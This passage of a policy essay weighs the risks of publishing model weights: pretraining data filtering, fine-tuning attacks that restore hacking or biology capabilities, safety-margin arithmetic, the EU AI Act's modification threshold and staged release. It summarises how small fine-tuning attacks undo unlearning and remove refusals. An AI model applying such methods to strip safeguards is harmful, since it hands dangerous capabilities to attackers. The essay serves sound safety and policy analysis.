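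Moonshot was more cautious with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026) gives scores from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

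| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One reason may be that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably left K3's existing knowledge of hacking in place. General programming skill probably also helps with the test. The scores don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to close the 9.5-point gap, but it may take little if the model already has most of the necessary skills.

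### Turning a data requirement into a release threshold

A developer could decide in advance that it will publish a model only if restoring a dangerous capability takes more data than a likely attacker can get. For this to mean anything, it would have to specify who the attacker is, what data and computing they have, what score counts as recovery, and how much room to leave for error. OpenAI's test covered most of these points:

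| Part of the threshold | In the gpt-oss test |
| --- | --- |
| Actor | A technically skilled group that can fine-tune a model but not build one like it |
| Data | Public datasets, OpenAI's internal collections and AI-generated examples |
| Budget | At least a million dollars of computing |
| Recovery threshold | "High" capability, judged partly by comparison with o3 |
| Safety margin | No number, but the fine-tuned model was below o3 on average |

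The safety margin can be a ratio:

margin = smallest amount of data that restored the capability in any test ÷ largest amount of suitable data the actor could get

Suppose a developer has filtered a dangerous subject out of pretraining and sets the recovery threshold at 45 per cent on a test written by experts. Its testers try many learning rates, training methods and kinds of data, and their best attack reaches the threshold after 60 million tokens. If the likely attacker could collect 5 million tokens of suitable text, the margin is a factor of 12. But if the attacker chooses text so carefully that each token is as effective as four of the testers', the margin falls to a factor of 3.

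Developers need to choose the recovery threshold with particular care. Estimates for undoing document filtering vary 3,000-fold, largely because some define recovery as matching a loss and others as answering factual questions. A developer who chose the wrong measure could therefore overstate or understate the margin by a factor of thousands. The threshold should also be tied to a real task, because a model could stay below 45 per cent on factual questions and still be useful to an attacker who can supply the facts in the prompt or connect the model to a browser.

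A large margin gives little protection if another open-weight model of similar ability already has the dangerous knowledge, because an attacker can use that model instead of the filtered one. The relevant measure is therefore the effort required by the easiest route across all available models. This comparison can also favour publication, since a new model adds little risk in a field where it offers attackers no easier or better route.

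### Scarce data and shrinking margins

For many attacks, good data is likely to cost more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues ran a 17-hour attack on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. They used the biology part of WMDP, a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to create, about 2,000 times as much as the computing. The comparison is rough, because the biology part alone would have cost less, an attacker who can download existing data pays almost nothing for it, and a larger model needs more processors.

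Even with access to OpenAI's computing and best training methods, Wallace and colleagues also listed the small size and patchy coverage of their data among the main limits on what they achieved. They add that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have.

Some of the most useful knowledge may never have been written down. To build one of the biology tests, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to describe laboratory procedures they had carried out themselves and that nobody could find online. The scientists supplied more than 100, and 52 met the quality standard. An attacker who wanted thousands of such descriptions for training would have to recruit many experts, and some might report the request.

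Leaving data out of a model's training offers much less protection when that data is public. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Anyone can download such genomes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites a study in which fine-tuning on 110 viral sequences partially restored the abilities that the developers had tried to prevent. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in protein models, where filtering was effective and selective but its effects did not necessarily last through fine-tuning.

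Even a good margin shrinks after release, because the weights stay the same while attacks improve. Researchers may find fine-tuning methods that need fewer examples, and someone may publish a better dataset. Stronger models can also write training data. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to create exercises for the laboratory skill on which gpt-oss was furthest behind experts. Those exercises didn't close the gap, but a more capable model might write better ones. GovAI notes that this kind of fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, but AI agents that write and run code can now do part of the work.

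If the margin halves at a steady rate, its lifetime is

lifetime = halving time × log₂(margin)

The margin is the amount of data required divided by the amount of suitable data an attacker can get. If better methods halve the requirement every year and the amount an attacker can get doubles every year, the margin falls by a factor of four each year, or by half every six months. A margin of 12 would then last about 21 months, and a margin of 3 would last less than ten months. To last five years, a margin would have to start at about 1,000.

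These rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, which could also change suddenly if someone leaked a good dataset. Still, the calculation shows why passing a test on release day is not enough. A company that hosts a model can repeat the test each year and tighten its controls. Once a company has published the weights, it can only warn people, so the margin has to last until defenders are ready or other open-weight models have made it irrelevant.

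### How European law treats modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. The Act does not specify when a person who fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider too. In guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As an indicative criterion, it uses

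computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

The guidelines note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. When someone fine-tunes all of a model's weights, the number of parameters stays the same, so tokens are a reasonable stand-in for computing. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens on a model pretrained on 550 billion:

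305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06 per cent

One-third of 550 billion is about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the attacks used. The attacks that restored unlearned knowledge with 50 documents or removed refusals with ten examples would be much further below the one-third threshold.

This comparison only illustrates the scale, because the law would probably not cover the model in that experiment. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose only above 10²³.

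A person who fine-tunes a larger model may not know how much computation was used to train it. The guidelines then use a fixed limit instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token, so fine-tuning a model like it on 305 million tokens would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/44,000 of the higher limit and 1/440 of the lower one.

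The rule determines who must meet a provider's obligations, so it doesn't imply that the European Commission thinks smaller modifications are safe. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to spare most people who fine-tune or adapt a model from those obligations. The guidelines call the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and say that few modifications may currently meet it. They are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

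The Commission holds that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of at least some smaller changes, probably including small fine-tuning attacks. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, even if they publish the weights. They can count safeguards towards that duty, but the Commission will not accept them as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk category.

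Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting access would work better against a hosted model than against one people have already downloaded.

### Competing grounds for a decision to publish

Several developers judge a release by how much risk it adds to what existing models pose. Wallace and colleagues gave this criterion more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a company can do little about an open-weight model after publishing it. The criterion is sound, within limits, because withholding a model does little for safety if attackers can download an equally useful one, and withholding it deprives everyone else of the benefits.

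Under this rule, however, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. If each new model may score up to three points above the best existing open-weight model, ten releases can raise the best score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Moonshot's October release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came close to being a real example. It scored below DeepSeek's open-weight model and so added little by that comparison, but its score was more than twice that of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had published less than three months earlier.

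Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) likewise treats the comparison with existing models as important but not sufficient. The company also asks whether a model would make harmful capabilities easier to use and whether defenders are ready for it. It proposes releasing powerful models in stages, starting with limited access through the developer's servers, then monitored public access, and eventually, if the evidence supports it, the weights. Before releasing the weights, the developer could let approved users fine-tune the model on its servers, where it can monitor them and revoke their access.

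Staged release gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses, and it lets a developer change its mind before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. But Thinking Machines Lab has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. It also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in one of the stages it recommends. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, defenders may also have little time, because others could publish a similar model before a developer finishes a year of staged release.

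Filtering pretraining data is another way to make publication safer. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, said in a University of Oxford announcement that filtering can help developers balance safety and innovation, and that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The quoted claim is too strong in general, because the experiments fine-tuned the models for at most 10,000 steps, and more or better data could teach them the subject. The results do support filtering as one condition of release, since it held up against fine-tuning much better than the safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

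UK AISI says developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. A regulator or customer should then ask what the developer removed, how much of it the filter missed, and how the model performed after fine-tuning on the removed subject. Thinking Machines Lab considers filtering an open research question and points out that a capable model might work out the removed material from general knowledge. Filtering is probably best suited to specialised facts that appear in few documents and are hard to deduce. It seems less suited to hacking, which overlaps so much with ordinary programming that K3.1 Pro still solved 81 per cent of the tasks in its test after Moonshot's cuts.

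Any of these restrictions would give up some of the benefits of open weights. According to UK AISI, organisations can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt them to their needs, and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of UK AISI's own. For example, Qi and colleagues needed the weights of both the aligned and the base models to show that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of a reply.

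Publishing weights also helps smaller companies compete. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how a company such as Moonshot can gain influence without the hardware to serve every user, because other firms can host its models. Thinking Machines Lab argues that without strong open-weight models, the knowledge of how to train and run AI could end up in only a few laboratories.

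Publishing weights also helps defenders. The team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and OpenAI has turned gpt-oss into filters that other developers can use to check content against their own safety policies. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with an older closed model, although the closed model got further. At the lower price, a hospital or small company could afford many more security checks, but so could a criminal afford many more attacks.

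The balance of these risks and benefits depends partly on what other developers are about to do. If a rival will publish a similar model in three months, waiting a year delays the risk by only three months and gives up some of the benefits. If nobody else is close, waiting gives defenders much more time, and the developer can still publish later.
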